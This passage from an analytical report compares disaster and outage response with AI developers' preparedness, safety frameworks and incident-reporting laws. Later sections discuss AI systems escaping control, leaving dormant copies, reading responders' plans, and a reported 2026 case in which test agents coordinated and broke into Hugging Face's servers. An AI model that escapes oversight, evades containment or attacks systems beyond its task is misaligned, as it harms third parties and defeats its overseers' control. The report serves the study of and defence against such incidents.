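A storm in Iowa in August 2020 provided a partial test. High winds cut off outside power to the Duane Arnold nuclear plant, but its permanent emergency generators started. *Loss of Offsite Power caused by High Winds during Derecho* (Hunter, 2021) estimated the chance that the event would have damaged the reactor core at about 1 in 1,250. When NRC analysts left the portable equipment out of the calculation, the risk rose about tenfold, to roughly 1 in 130.

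The NRC describes this as a significant safety benefit. That holds if the model is right, but the figure is only an estimate of how the equipment would have performed if the permanent generators had failed. The estimate also depends on the people using the equipment. Multiplying the assumed rate of human error by five raised the estimated risk by 135%, while multiplying hardware failure rates by ten raised it by only 57%. Training therefore seems at least as important as buying more reliable equipment.

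Portable equipment is less reliable than permanent equipment. Industry data that the NRC audited suggest portable diesel generators fail to start three times as often as installed ones, and stop running five times as often. Those estimates are uncertain because the data are sparse. In routine tests, staff rarely run portable equipment for more than an hour, but in a disaster they might need it for days.

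### Where relationships and reserves come from

The third step of the argument doesn't follow from the other two. Responders may depart from the plan and rely on people they know and equipment they have, but earlier planning may be why they have both. Boston's commanders got to know one another partly by planning large events together. New York's pier, South Korea's approval rule and the US depots all came from preparing for emergencies. So a comparison between cities with equally good relationships and equal reserves would leave out the main ways planning helps.

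This reply holds for planning, but less well for the written document. Boston's commanders could have become friends while producing a plan that nobody read. Some of the most useful relationships and resources, such as New York's tugboat crews and Boston's trauma centres, also had nothing to do with emergency planning. A planner can't take credit for those, though a good one would find out that they exist.

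Written documents matter most when people who have never met need their work to fit together. A technician in Memphis and an engineer at a plant in another state don't have to know each other if they use the same connector. In Boston, dispatchers told arriving police not to block the routes that ambulances needed, and the roads mostly stayed clear. In Watertown, nobody seems to have kept the roads clear, and a standard reminder from dispatchers might have helped more than friendships between responders.

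In 2002 Congress ordered the creation of the National Incident Management System, a common way of organising emergency work, so that agencies could cooperate even if they had never met. Leonard and colleagues found that Boston's commanders had absorbed its principles but that officers on the street had not learned to put them into practice. The officers in Watertown did not know one another and had not practised the system enough. It could have made up for their being strangers only if they had trained to use it.

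The same reasoning applies to technical reserves, so Hugging Face advises companies to vet an AI model for investigations before they need it.

### The cost of relying on them

Reserves are expensive to maintain and easy to cut. In 2006, California began spending more than $200 million on mobile hospitals, masks and ventilators for a pandemic. In 2011, during a budget crisis, it stopped paying for their upkeep, which cost about $5.8 million a year. The mobile hospitals were no longer available to the state when COVID-19 arrived. Few people defend an unused stockpile when budgets are tight. The US nuclear depots are better protected from cuts because the plants need them to comply with federal rules and have signed contracts to share the cost.

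Relationships expire as well. If a fraction *q* of staff leave each year, and leaving is equally likely for everyone, the chance that two people who know each other are both still in their jobs after *t* years is:

(1 − *q*)^(2*t*)

If 15% of staff left each year, only 38% of such pairs would remain after three years. Joint work creates new relationships, but only if the organisations keep doing it.

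Personal contact also can't connect every organisation in a very large emergency. The 346 organisations at the Nanticoke fire formed nearly 60,000 possible pairs, too many to introduce through meetings. Relationships can make particular people hard to replace. By the end of the search in Watertown, many commanders had been awake for 36 hours or more. Few had a deputy they trusted to take over, and the deputies were exhausted too. Leonard and colleagues recommend training more people for senior roles so that commanders can rest.

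Finally, informal networks leave people out. In Watertown, commanders sent a local police officer who belonged to a regional team to a rooftop. An officer already there told him that another agency was running the operation and he wasn't needed, even though local officers knew the streets and possible lines of fire best. He refused to leave, and both stayed. A new AI developer could be excluded in the same way if emergency coordination depended on friendships among staff at companies that already belong to an industry body. A published contact point and an agreed procedure would let the newcomer ask for help without knowing anyone.

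## Do response plans help in cyberattacks and software outages?

Large online services fail far more often than most cities suffer disasters, and their computers record roughly when each failure began and ended. Computing should therefore provide the best evidence on whether preparation speeds up a response. It is also the closest comparison for AI developers, whose models run on the same kind of infrastructure.

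### Measuring recovery

Engineers often judge a response by mean time to recovery, also called mean time to repair (MTTR). They add up how long it took to restore service in each incident and divide by the number of incidents. Together with mean time to failure (MTTF), which is how long a service runs on average before it fails, this determines how much of the time the service works:

availability = MTTF ÷ (MTTF + MTTR)

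If a service runs for 600 hours between failures, cutting the average recovery from three hours to one removes about two thirds of the downtime. Making it fail a third as often would have the same effect.

The average outage length can be misleading when a few outages last much longer than the rest. If a company has ten outages in a year, nine lasting 30 minutes and one lasting 15 hours, the average is 117 minutes, almost four times the length of a typical outage.

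| Invented case | Mean (minutes) | Median (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 117 | 30 |
| Engineers fix the nine short outages three times faster | 99 | 10 |
| Engineers fix the long outage twice as fast | 72 | 30 |
| All ten outages happen to be short | 30 | 30 |

Tripling the speed of nine responses out of ten improves the mean by only 15%. In the last row, the mean is almost four times better, even though the engineers did nothing differently. If each outage has a one in ten chance of being long, about a third of years with ten outages will have no long ones. The median varies less from year to year, but it does not reflect the long outage at all, and that outage may matter most.

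Štěpán Davidovič, a Google engineer, found the same problem with real incident records in *Incident Metrics in SRE* (2021). When he simulated shortening incidents by 10%, the mean duration often rose anyway.

### Google's threefold figure

The best-known number in this field comes from the *Introduction* to Google's 2016 book on site reliability engineering, the company's method for keeping services running. It claims that engineers who have worked out what to do beforehand and written it in a "playbook" recover a service about three times faster than engineers who are "winging it". Google doesn't say how many outages the figure is based on, what period they cover, or how it made the comparison.

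The comparison probably measures the effect of more than a playbook. Google describes its better responder as a "practiced" engineer with a playbook, and its engineers rehearse with a role-playing exercise called the Wheel of Misfortune. It also aims for no more than two events per on-call shift, so that engineers have time to handle each one properly and write up what happened. An engineer with a playbook, practice and time may well recover a service three times faster than one with none of them, but we couldn't tell how much of the difference was due to the playbook. Engineers also tend to write playbooks for failures they have seen before, which are easier to fix even without one. The chapter's author founded Google's site reliability team and is describing the success of his own methods.

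Microsoft has published better evidence. *AutoTSG* (Shetty, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) matched more than 4,000 of the company's troubleshooting guides, which are much like playbooks, to thousands of incidents. It found that engineers used the guides widely and that the guides significantly reduced the effort of ending an incident, though engineers' familiarity with the faults could explain some of that reduction too. Feedback from more than 400 on-call engineers also pointed to serious gaps in the guides' quality.

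A randomised drill could test playbooks more directly. It would need to include some faults that the playbooks' writers had not foreseen, because engineers could lose time if a playbook led them to investigate the wrong cause.

### How engineers end outages

*How to Fight Production Incidents?* (Ghosh, Shetty and colleagues, 2022) studied 152 serious incidents in Microsoft Teams, a meeting and messaging service. Faults in code or configuration caused about 40% of them, but engineers ended nearly 80% of all the incidents without fixing any code or configuration. Rollback was the most common remedy, at about a fifth. In other cases, engineers changed the infrastructure, for instance by moving work to healthy machines.

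So engineers usually contained the problem first and repaired its cause later. A few general measures are therefore worth preparing, because staff can use them before they understand the fault. Google reports that about 70% of its outages come from changes to a live system, and recommends releasing changes gradually, detecting problems quickly and rolling back faulty changes automatically. But if the Microsoft figures are typical, changes cause far more outages than rollback ends.

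Missing alarms, poor documentation, manual steps and slow deployment of fixes contributed to slow responses at Microsoft. A better-written plan could improve the documentation, but the other problems need engineering work.

There is less evidence on AI services. *An Empirical Characterization of Outages and Incidents in Public Services for Large Language Models* (Chu, Talluri and colleagues, 2025) covers eight services from three providers. Failures of OpenAI's ChatGPT took longer to resolve than those of Anthropic's Claude, but happened less often. This doesn't show that Anthropic was better prepared, since having many small failures can easily shorten a company's average recovery time. The data also come from the companies' own incident reports, and each company decides what to report.

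OpenAI took more than 15 hours to recover fully from an outage in June 2025, although it says alerts reached its engineers immediately. At 11:36 p.m., a routine update disconnected many of the company's servers from the network. Engineers began reinstalling the affected machines at 2:00 a.m. and had an automatic method for restarting the remaining ones at 6:49 a.m. ChatGPT's error rate reached about 35%, and full recovery took until 3:00 that afternoon.

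Faster detection would have saved almost no time. OpenAI blames part of the delay on a lack of "break-glass" tools, emergency tools that engineers could have built in advance to restore the machines' connections quickly. OpenAI switched off the automatic updates and planned regular recovery drills. Earlier drills might have revealed that the tools were missing.

### Response plans in cyberattacks

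Recovery times are harder to interpret for cyberattacks than for faulty updates, because an attacker can adapt to the response and may have been inside a network for months before anyone starts measuring the recovery time. Most of the figures also come from companies that sell security services or insurance.

*Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (Woods and Seymour, 2024) reviewed studies of how well security measures work. The most effective was finding and reducing what an organisation exposes to the internet (attack surface management), followed by installing security fixes promptly. Both mainly prevent break-ins rather than speed up recovery. Woods and Seymour also concluded that how an organisation implements a measure matters more than whether it has the measure. If that is true of response plans, researchers will learn little from surveys that cover only whether a company has one.

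IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report* for 2023, which covers 553 organisations that had suffered a breach, separates testing a response plan from having a response team. Organisations that did both took 252 days on average to identify and contain the breach, compared with 306 days for those that did neither. Those that tested a plan but had no response team were 48 days faster than those that did neither, so testing was associated with most of the 54-day difference.

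These figures don't show how much an untested plan helps. They also don't show that testing caused the faster response, because organisations that test plans may also have better monitoring and more staff. IBM sells incident response services, including exercises, so it benefits when readers conclude that they need them.

Marsh McLennan, which sells cyber insurance and advice, has compared clients' answers to security questionnaires with their insurance claims. In 2025 it reported that organisations that held response exercises were about 13% less likely to have a significant cyber incident. Exercises prepare staff to respond after an attacker gets in, so they may help staff stop some attacks before they become serious enough for a claim. But companies that hold exercises probably also install security fixes promptly, which would make exercises appear to prevent incidents even if they had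 no effect.

For *AI Security Priorities*, more than 20 AI security leaders and experts ranked possible projects. Response frameworks and playbooks came third for cost-effectiveness but did not make the list of the ten most important projects. These rankings reflect informed opinion and do not measure what playbooks achieve.

### Backups, and what Maersk was missing

The evidence for backups is stronger, partly because the mechanism is simple, since no plan can restore data without a copy. In a 2024 survey by the security company Sophos of almost 3,000 organisations hit by ransomware, 46% of those whose backups survived had fully recovered within a week, compared with 26% of those whose backups were compromised. The median cost of recovery was $375,000 in the first group and $3 million in the second. Backups can't explain the whole difference, because skilled attackers are more likely to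 reach the backups and also do more damage elsewhere. Sophos also sells protection against ransomware.

The shipping company Maersk was almost in that position in June 2017, when destructive software called NotPetya spread from Ukraine through its network. According to Andy Greenberg's 2018 account of the recovery in *Wired*, staff had backups of most individual servers, between three and seven days old, but could find no backup of the domain controllers, the servers that store a map of the network and control who can use what. The other backups were of little use without them.

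Maersk had about 150 domain controllers, which constantly copied data to one another so that any of them could replace one that failed. This protects very well against independent failures. Even if each controller had a one in two chance of failing on a given day, the chance of losing all 150 would be 2^(−150), or effectively zero. That calculation doesn't apply to NotPetya, because it attacked every server it could reach and so the failures were not independent.

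One domain controller in Ghana survived because a power cut had disconnected it before the attack. Its internet connection was too slow to send the data to the recovery centre in England, and none of the Ghanaian staff had a British visa. One of them flew to Nigeria and gave the hard drive to a colleague, who took it to London. Maersk's chairman later said the company had reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers in ten days. The attack cost Maersk between $250 million and $300 million.

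The staff improvised impressively, but their recovery depended on a power cut that had disconnected one domain controller from the network. Maersk could have had the same protection at very little cost by keeping an up-to-date copy of a domain controller offline. Managers had approved and funded a security upgrade before the attack. Greenberg reports that senior IT staff, whose bonuses did not depend on the upgrade, never carried it out.

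### The PHP emergency

In October 2026, defenders had a chance to act together before an attack. PHP is a programming language used on roughly 70% of websites. Two flaws in it, together known as PHP2Shell, could let an attacker take over a server. PHP's maintainers had known about one of the flaws since a 2024 audit but had not fixed it. In *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026), the PHP Foundation, the nonprofit that supports the language, explains that every possible fix risked breaking other software or causing new problems, and that nobody knew how to use the flaw to take over a server. The security team worked by consensus and could not agree on which risk to take, so work stalled and restarted for months.

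On 11 August 2026, the security company Calif reported a way to exploit the flaws, and fixing them became the Foundation's top priority. According to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, Calif had used one of OpenAI's models, and another security company, Wiz, found both flaws independently. PHP's maintainers worked on the fixes for two months while OpenAI, Wiz, the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare and others helped prepare protections. Whittaker's *PHP had a rough week for security* (2026) explains that the group aimed to protect as many servers as possible by getting the fixes to the biggest web hosts before the public release on 21 October.

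This depended on secrecy, because attackers can study a fix to work out the flaw. The PHP Foundation's *A guide for PHP project maintainers* (2026), published eight days after Calif's report, says maintainers should keep a flaw private until a fixed version exists, and should not even push the fix to a public branch.

Secrecy began to fail in the last two days. Rumours spread on social media, and Calif accidentally published a video of its attack working. The Foundation warned users a day earlier than planned, before the fix was ready to download. Then Chainguard, which had received the fix in advance for its own customers, published software containing it before the official release. Chainguard's chief executive said that reports of attacks justified this, but Barnes (2026) argues in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* that those reports don't withstand scrutiny. Amazon later said that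 some attackers had exploited the flaws before they became public, which gives the executive's argument some support but doesn't show what Chainguard knew at the time. The early release protected Chainguard's customers sooner, but it also let attackers examine the fix while everyone else was still waiting for it.

*How the security community found the PHP flaws* (Krazit, 2026) describes the process as a model of cooperation that broke down "at the moment of truth". But the preparation had already produced fixes and other defences. *Widespread PHP Flaw May Cause Many Site Outages Today* (Krebs, 2026) reports that Cloudflare switched on filters against the attack at 03:02 UTC on the day of the release. The filters gave some protection to websites whose owners had not yet installed the fix.

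Many organisations took their websites offline while they waited. The Netherlands shut down DigiD, the login system for its public services, and MoveTheNeedle.news' *PHP security flaws force a global reckoning over website shutdowns* (2026) discusses whether such disruption was necessary. A shutdown is worthwhile if the reduction in the chance of a break-in, multiplied by the damage a break-in would cause, exceeds the cost of being offline. If a day offline costs €1 million and a break-in would cost €50 million, a one-day shutdown is justified when it lowers the chance of a break-in by more than 2 percentage points. Shutting down a system that gives access to millions of people's records could be reasonable even if no attack came.

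Whittaker reports that the secret largely held and that the expected wave of mass attacks did not follow at first. He thinks coordination probably protected many servers, but he also credits luck, because the flaws were hard to exploit. Attackers exploited Log4Shell, a 2021 flaw, very quickly, but a single line of text could trigger it. This difference makes it hard to judge how much coordination helped by comparing PHP2Shell with Log4Shell.

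The damage is also uncertain. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* describes a limited problem in late October, while an early November headline on *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (Ferreira, 2026) describes an exploit that "ravages servers". Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, was still asking in December whether the security industry had overreacted. The absence of mass attacks can't settle that question, because either a small danger or a good defence could explain it.

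Coordination also helped less with servers that nobody maintains. An analysis that Greig cites found 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP, at least 758,000 of them on versions that were no longer supported. The security group Cisco Talos estimated that about half of vulnerable systems might never receive a fix. In November, *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* (Arghire, 2026) reported another flaw that reopened the attack route, so the first fix did not end the emergency even for owners who had acted quickly.

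OpenAI has since turned the experience into a five-stage plan for flaws that AI finds. Under the plan, maintainers decide who learns of a flaw first, according to Zorz (2026) in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*. The people they tell still have to keep the flaw secret. The PHP Foundation has also changed its procedures, and expects fixes stuck on difficult trade-offs to reach its leaders much sooner. A similar rule in 2024 might have given the maintainers two years to repair the first flaw instead of two months.

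## What have AI developers prepared, and does it fit the danger?

AI developers can describe the emergencies they are preparing for only loosely, whereas the PHP maintainers knew exactly which flaws they had to fix. Most of what the developers have published covers the time before an emergency starts. The main documents are safety frameworks, in which a company explains how it will identify, assess and reduce catastrophic risks from its models. Twenty companies have promised to publish one. Twelve had done so by December 2025, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

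### What the safety frameworks cover

A framework consists mainly of "if-then" commitments. The company picks a dangerous capability, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, and decides how to test for it. It then names the safeguards it will add if a model reaches a set threshold. In May 2025, Anthropic turned on stronger protections for its model Claude Opus 4 because it could not clearly rule out that the model had reached one of these thresholds. Like OpenAI's 30-minute rule for alerts, this commitment let staff act without first proving the danger was real.

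These commitments mostly apply before anything has gone wrong. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* recommends that China require such frameworks, and compares them with the four phases in the country's emergency law: prevention and preparation, watching for early signs, response, and rebuilding. The core of a framework fits the first two phases. The researchers say they care more about fire-resistant buildings than about fire escapes. That priority is sensible, but a developer whose model is already causing harm needs a way to respond.

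The term "response plan" can hide this gap. According to *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a 2025 comparison, Google DeepMind writes a response plan after a model reaches an alert threshold in testing, to handle the model's greater capability. Brennen recommends a different kind of plan, which gives staff instructions before a model's release for what to do with it if it fails.

Outsiders also find it hard to judge what a company would do in an emergency. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which scored the twelve companies' documents, found the commitments too vague to show whether planned responses were adequate or whether a company had kept them. The median score was about 18%. A company that adopted every other company's best practices would score 54%. The scores apply only to the documents, so a company with a poor score might still have an excellent on-call team.

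A company can also withdraw a commitment. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate, arguing that one company acting alone could not solve the problem. Hospitals usually revise their emergency plans to make them work better, but a developer may also revise its plan because the old one would have been expensive to follow.

Few leading developers have published plans for shutting down a model that resists human control, according to an assessment by the standards group Guidelight, reported in SecureWorld's *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Exposes a Real AI Containment Gap*. The others may have unpublished plans. OpenAI, for instance, has an AI Safety Incident Response Plan. Future of Life Institute's *Internal Monitoring and Control Interventions* (2025) describes one developer whose documented emergency plan specifies what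 triggers it, names an incident commander and keeps a round-the-clock duty roster. The company had also held at least one full live drill in the previous year. If that description is accurate, the company has done much of what the evidence from Manchester supports, although outsiders would still need to know what problems the drill found and whether anyone fixed them.

Other companies may have prepared much less. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. These grades cover safety in general, so they are only a rough guide to how the companies would handle an emergency. xAI failed even though it is one of the twelve companies with a published framework.

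### Guides to the response itself

Several organisations have written guides for responding to incidents once they begin. In-Q-Tel's guide lists nine topics for a company's response policy. The policy should say who takes part, who decides, who is accountable and who will revise the procedures. It should also cover how to judge urgency, reproduce and verify the incident, preserve evidence, and communicate. The ninth topic is "surveillance vs. interdiction", or whether to watch a misbehaving system or stop it at once. Investigators may learn more about the cause by watching, but the harm continues in the meantime. It is much easier for engineers and lawyers to settle on a rule for this beforehand than during a break-in.

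This list, like the Frontier Model Forum's guidance, follows ordinary computer security practice. That makes it credible for ordinary failures, but it includes no evidence that companies using it respond better to incidents.

China has something closer to an official response plan. In September 2025, a national standards committee issued emergency guidelines for generative AI services. They sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and recommend measures for all four phases of an emergency. The government's national emergency plan also lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. But the guidelines are not binding, and China's AI rules so far deal mainly with harmful content and security breaches. A company could follow the guidelines carefully without knowing how to recover a model that had copied itself elsewhere.

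### Planning for the day after

*AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reports that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies have been privately working through what would happen after a catastrophic AI event. They think the most likely event is a cyberattack that cuts people off from banks, the internet, or even power and water. Many people in the industry told Curi they expect a major event within six to twelve months.

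According to Curi, this planning focuses mainly on educating members of Congress. The executives do not expect regulation to pass now, but they want to shape the laws that politicians will turn to after a disaster. This could help, because politicians who already understand the technology may make fewer mistakes under pressure, just as Boston's commanders benefited from having met before the bombing. But briefings would not restore a water supply that an incident had cut off. They are also partly lobbying, because the companies have a commercial interest in what those laws contain.

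OpenAI told Curi that its teams work through a range of scenarios and do not treat them as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment. Curi's report is about executives and political planning, so it isn't evidence of how often engineers at these companies practise stopping a model.

The US government may not be ready either. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, argued that the government needs its own capacity to manage and contain serious AI incidents, and that the administration's AI Action Plan left open how to build that capacity and who would have the authority to act.

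### What the law requires

Laws on AI incidents mainly require developers to tell the authorities what happened. The table sets out the rules in California and New York and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's binding AI Act.

| Rule | Starting date | Time allowed for reporting | What it requires of the response |
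|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Large developers must publish and follow a framework that describes how they respond to critical incidents |
| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | Much the same, in nearly identical wording |
| EU code of practice | Published July 2025 | 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | Companies that sign must restrict, withdraw or recall a model if its risks become unacceptable |

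Each rule requires a little more than a report. But none requires a live drill or sets a time limit for containing an incident, so a developer could meet every deadline while its model was still breaking into other people's computers.

California's approach also gives companies a reason to keep their frameworks vague. The state can fine a large developer for breaking its own framework, so a company that promises to withdraw a model within an hour takes on a legal risk it could avoid by promising "appropriate measures". The maximum fine is $1 million, which is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company the law counts as large, so bad publicity may matter more. New York's fines for repeat violations go up to $3 million.

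California's law also leaves out some near misses. Losing control of a model counts as a critical incident only if somebody dies or is injured. A separate category covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A developer that regains control before anyone is hurt might not have to report the incident, even though other companies could learn a lot from how it did so.

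A bill from two members of Congress, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would require a kill switch for AI models. In August, Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (2026) argued that the summer's incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic showed the need for one. Experts have questioned whether anyone could turn off all AI systems. That is a good objection to a universal switch, but a weaker one to requiring each developer to be able to stop the models on its own computers.

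### Emergencies faster than a meeting

All this preparation borrows from fields with longer experience of emergencies, and AI may differ from them in ways that make their methods unsafe to copy. For example, AI agents can act and react to one another faster than people can follow, so an incident might be over before the right people have joined a call. A developer might have only minutes to respond, whereas surviving equipment at Fukushima Daini gave staff about 58 hours to improvise a repair.

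Gruetzemacher proposes automatic circuit-breakers. Such devices halted trading on US stock exchanges on four days in March 2020, and they shut down nuclear reactors when instruments detect dangerous conditions. If AI incidents happen very fast, written rules and tested equipment matter more than they do in a flood, because nobody will have time to improvise.

Automatic triggers work best for steps that are cheap and easy to reverse. Suppose a precaution costs *C* and would prevent harm *L* if the alarm is real. It is worth taking when the probability that the alarm is real is greater than *C* ÷ *L*. If pausing a test costs $50,000 and might prevent $5 million of damage, the probability only has to exceed 1%. If disconnecting a region's networks costs $4 billion and might prevent $8 billion of damage, it has to exceed 50%. A machine can safely make the first decision many times a month, but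 it should not make the second on a weak signal. Gruetzemacher also thinks automatic triggers are generally unsuitable for the most drastic measures, because a false alarm would do so much harm.

He suggests that authorities take a drastic step once the damage from an incident is roughly as large as the damage the step would cause. Under that rule, they could act too late. If damage doubles every hour and a shutdown takes six hours to work, the total will reach 64 times the threshold before it stops growing. Acting also cannot undo the harm already done, so authorities should compare the harm the step would cause with the further harm they expect it to prevent.

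A similar problem arises with AI systems that deliberately resist control. Gruetzemacher proposes responding with increasingly severe measures, each authorised by more senior people than the last. But he also describes a short period just after such a system escapes, when it still depends on computers that responders can identify. Containment is easiest then, and waiting for a minister's approval could use up the whole period. Whoever is on duty would need authority, agreed in advance, to take the less severe measures without further approval.

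Also, not all AI incidents happen quickly. OpenAI had seen its first warning signs weeks before the security incident of July 2026. Gruetzemacher describes a "slow capture", in which people come to depend on AI over several years and lose the skills to manage without it. An automatic halt would be little help with that. The more useful lesson would be that people stop paying for reserves they haven't used, as happened with California's abandoned mobile hospitals.

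### Emergencies nobody has imagined

The next AI incident may also differ from every scenario that planners have rehearsed, just as the UK prepared for influenza and got a coronavirus. Somani and colleagues found no consensus on which capabilities could lead to a loss of control or what the best warning signs would be, and models may behave differently in tests than in use. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) adds that laws and company policies now refer to loss of control without a shared definition that anyone could act on.

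If the demands of the response recur in every disaster, as Quarantelli argues, a company can prepare for them without knowing what the disaster will be. It can decide who may stop a model, for instance, without knowing why somebody will want to stop it. Nearly all of In-Q-Tel's nine topics concern such demands. Chatham House, a British policy institute, proposes something similar for governments, with international organisations preparing modular tools that they can combine as needed. For example, they could extend existing arrangements for financial crises to cover shocks that AI causes.

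In early 2026, a new open-source AI agent called OpenClaw spread rapidly through companies and local governments in China. The national computer emergency team warned that it might misunderstand an instruction and delete emails or important production data. Regulators quickly restricted its use in state-owned companies and government agencies, citing data security. Restricting access is a general measure that doesn't require a full understanding of the fault, like the rollbacks that end many software outages.

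Unusual scenarios can be useful practice, too. *Infinite Potential*, by Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, reports on exercises about a "robot insurgency". Participants can learn which agency they would call even if the scenario never happens. Similarly, New York had reserved a pier for a bioterrorism exercise and used it after a different kind of attack.

Many AI failures so far have also been fairly mundane. In-Q-Tel and a partner examined 169 publicly reported incidents from 1988 to 2021 and found that 95% were unintentional, meaning that no attacker was involved. But these incidents happened before companies gave AI agents broad access to computers, so they are a poor guide to how often today's systems will fail in unfamiliar ways.

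The general approach is weakest when the system works against the responders. An AI system with access to a company's messages might read the emergency plan, so staff would need a way to communicate that the system cannot see. Police and computer security teams already deal with opponents who adapt, so their experience is more relevant here than research on earthquakes. But responders first have to recognise which kind of incident they are facing. Gruetzemacher recommends quite different measures for accidents and for systems that resist control, and acknowledges that his framework does not include a way to tell them apart.

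Developers can also reduce how much they need to foresee. *The Loss of Control Playbook* recommends limiting where a company uses an AI system, what tools it has and what it may do without permission. A bank can bar an agent from transferring money without predicting every reason the agent might go wrong. Such limits help prevent incidents, and they also make the response easier because responders can start from a short list of things the system could have done.

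### Harm that cannot be recalled

Some harm from AI is permanent. A company can withdraw its own model, but it cannot retrieve stolen data, erase dangerous instructions that people have copied, or recall a model whose weights anyone can download.

Emergency planners already deal with irreversible harm, though. Nobody can reverse a death in a flood, but preparation still helps by preventing further deaths. If recovery from an AI incident is impossible, a developer should devote less to restoring service and more to detecting trouble early and limiting what a system can access. Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone notices.

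An AI system that could restart after responders had stopped it would differ even more from most disasters, such as floods, which do not resume when responders leave. Gruetzemacher imagines a system that leaves dormant copies on other people's devices and restarts once conditions return to normal. The closest comparison is an epidemic, in which infections can rise again when governments lift restrictions too early. Public health officials can test people for the virus, but nobody has an equivalent test for every device that might hold part of a model.

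The response could also do permanent damage. Turning off power to stop an AI system would endanger people who depend on medical equipment, and a long outage would disrupt supplies of food, water and medicine. Gruetzemacher therefore recommends preparing society to withstand such measures, partly because leaders are more likely to order a shutdown in time if they expect society to survive it. Much of this is ordinary disaster preparation, such as backup power and food reserves, which would also be useful in a storm.

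The disaster evidence applies most directly to how AI developers behave as organisations. Their staff can ignore alerts, lose phone numbers and leave known faults unfixed as easily as a police force's can. The evidence is much less helpful for predicting how an AI system would behave once it was out of control, and that behaviour determines whether any containment measure would work.

### A plan for the worst case

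Lee Clarke's work on fantasy documents suggests testing a plan by asking whether anyone has carried out its central task at the planned scale, and whether the people and equipment for it exist. Gruetzemacher's framework is an academic proposal rather than a company's plan, but it is specific enough to test this way.

The mildest measures, such as isolating a system or shutting down a single data centre, do well and are close to what companies already do. The middle level involves disconnecting networks or whole groups of data centres, possibly in several countries. Parts of this are possible, since governments have cut off their own citizens' internet access, but they did so to stop people from communicating, not to trap software that might already have spread.

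The most drastic response would be for authorities to deliberately shut down power and other critical infrastructure over a wide area. Nobody has done this. When Spain and Portugal lost power in April 2025, engineers restored nearly all of it within a day, with help from France and Morocco. Taking comfort from that recovery would be the mistake Clarke described, of treating an enormous task as a larger version of a familiar one. In an AI emergency, neighbouring countries might have no power to spare, and authorities might have to keep the electricity off until they were sure the threat had gone.

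The comparisons with stock markets and reactors need the same caution. Exchanges can halt trading automatically because they all use the same share index and follow the same rule, but AI has no equivalent agreed measure of danger. Automatic shutdown was only the start of the response at Fukushima Daiichi, where reactors 1 to 3 shut down when the earthquake struck but still melted down because the fuel kept producing heat.

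Some of the equipment does not exist either. Gruetzemacher discusses building an AI system to find and destroy one that has escaped. He calls this hypothetical and points out that the new system would probably need to be as free of constraints as its target, so responders might have two dangerous systems to deal with. He also says it is unclear which organisations could manage the large programme of security work that his framework requires.

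Still, he states most of these weaknesses himself. The framework leaves out detection and verification, barely covers how countries would cooperate, and by his own account needs much more work before anyone could use it. BP's oil spill plan contained no such admissions. A plan is a fantasy document only if it reassures people, and this one mostly doesn't. It could become a fantasy document if a government copied the ladder into its emergency plan without asking power grid operators whether they could carry out the top step.

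## What did the Hugging Face incident show about a developer's response plan?

Gruetzemacher's framework has never been used in an emergency, but OpenAI already had a response plan when its models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. OpenAI has since published a detailed account of what its staff noticed and when.

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, using exercises from a test called ExploitGym on computers without direct internet access. It left off some of the safeguards in its products so that the test would show the models' full ability. OpenAI meant each copy of a model, or agent, to work alone, but about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*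 (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a report by researchers from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

OpenAI reports that between 11 and 13 July, agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private code repositories. Hugging Face found that the only customer content the agents opened was five datasets apparently connected with this kind of test, according to its timeline, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). No one had told the agents to do any of this.

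### Where the days went

The table divides OpenAI's response into stages. The times are in UTC and come from the company's technical report.

| Period | Length | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| First message on the board (12 May) until a team saw such activity (late May) | About 2 weeks | Detecting |
| Late May until a monitoring alert (27 June) | About a month | Recognising |
| Staff let the test continue (27 June) until they opened a security incident (5 July) | 8 days | Deciding |
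| Security incident opened (5 July, 19:50) until the rebuilt service was running (6 July, 01:16) | 5 hours 26 minutes | Acting |
| Agents back on the internet (8 July, 00:06) until the next alert (19 July, 12:03) | 11½ days | Detecting |
| That alert until staff began stopping the tests (19 July, 17:37) | 5 hours 34 minutes | Recognising, deciding and acting |
| The same alert until OpenAI made the connection with Hugging Face (20 July) | Less than 2 days | Recognising |

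Staff began stopping the tests on 19 July, 68 days after the first message. They spent at most 11 hours of that time acting, so faster engineers could have shortened the delay very little.

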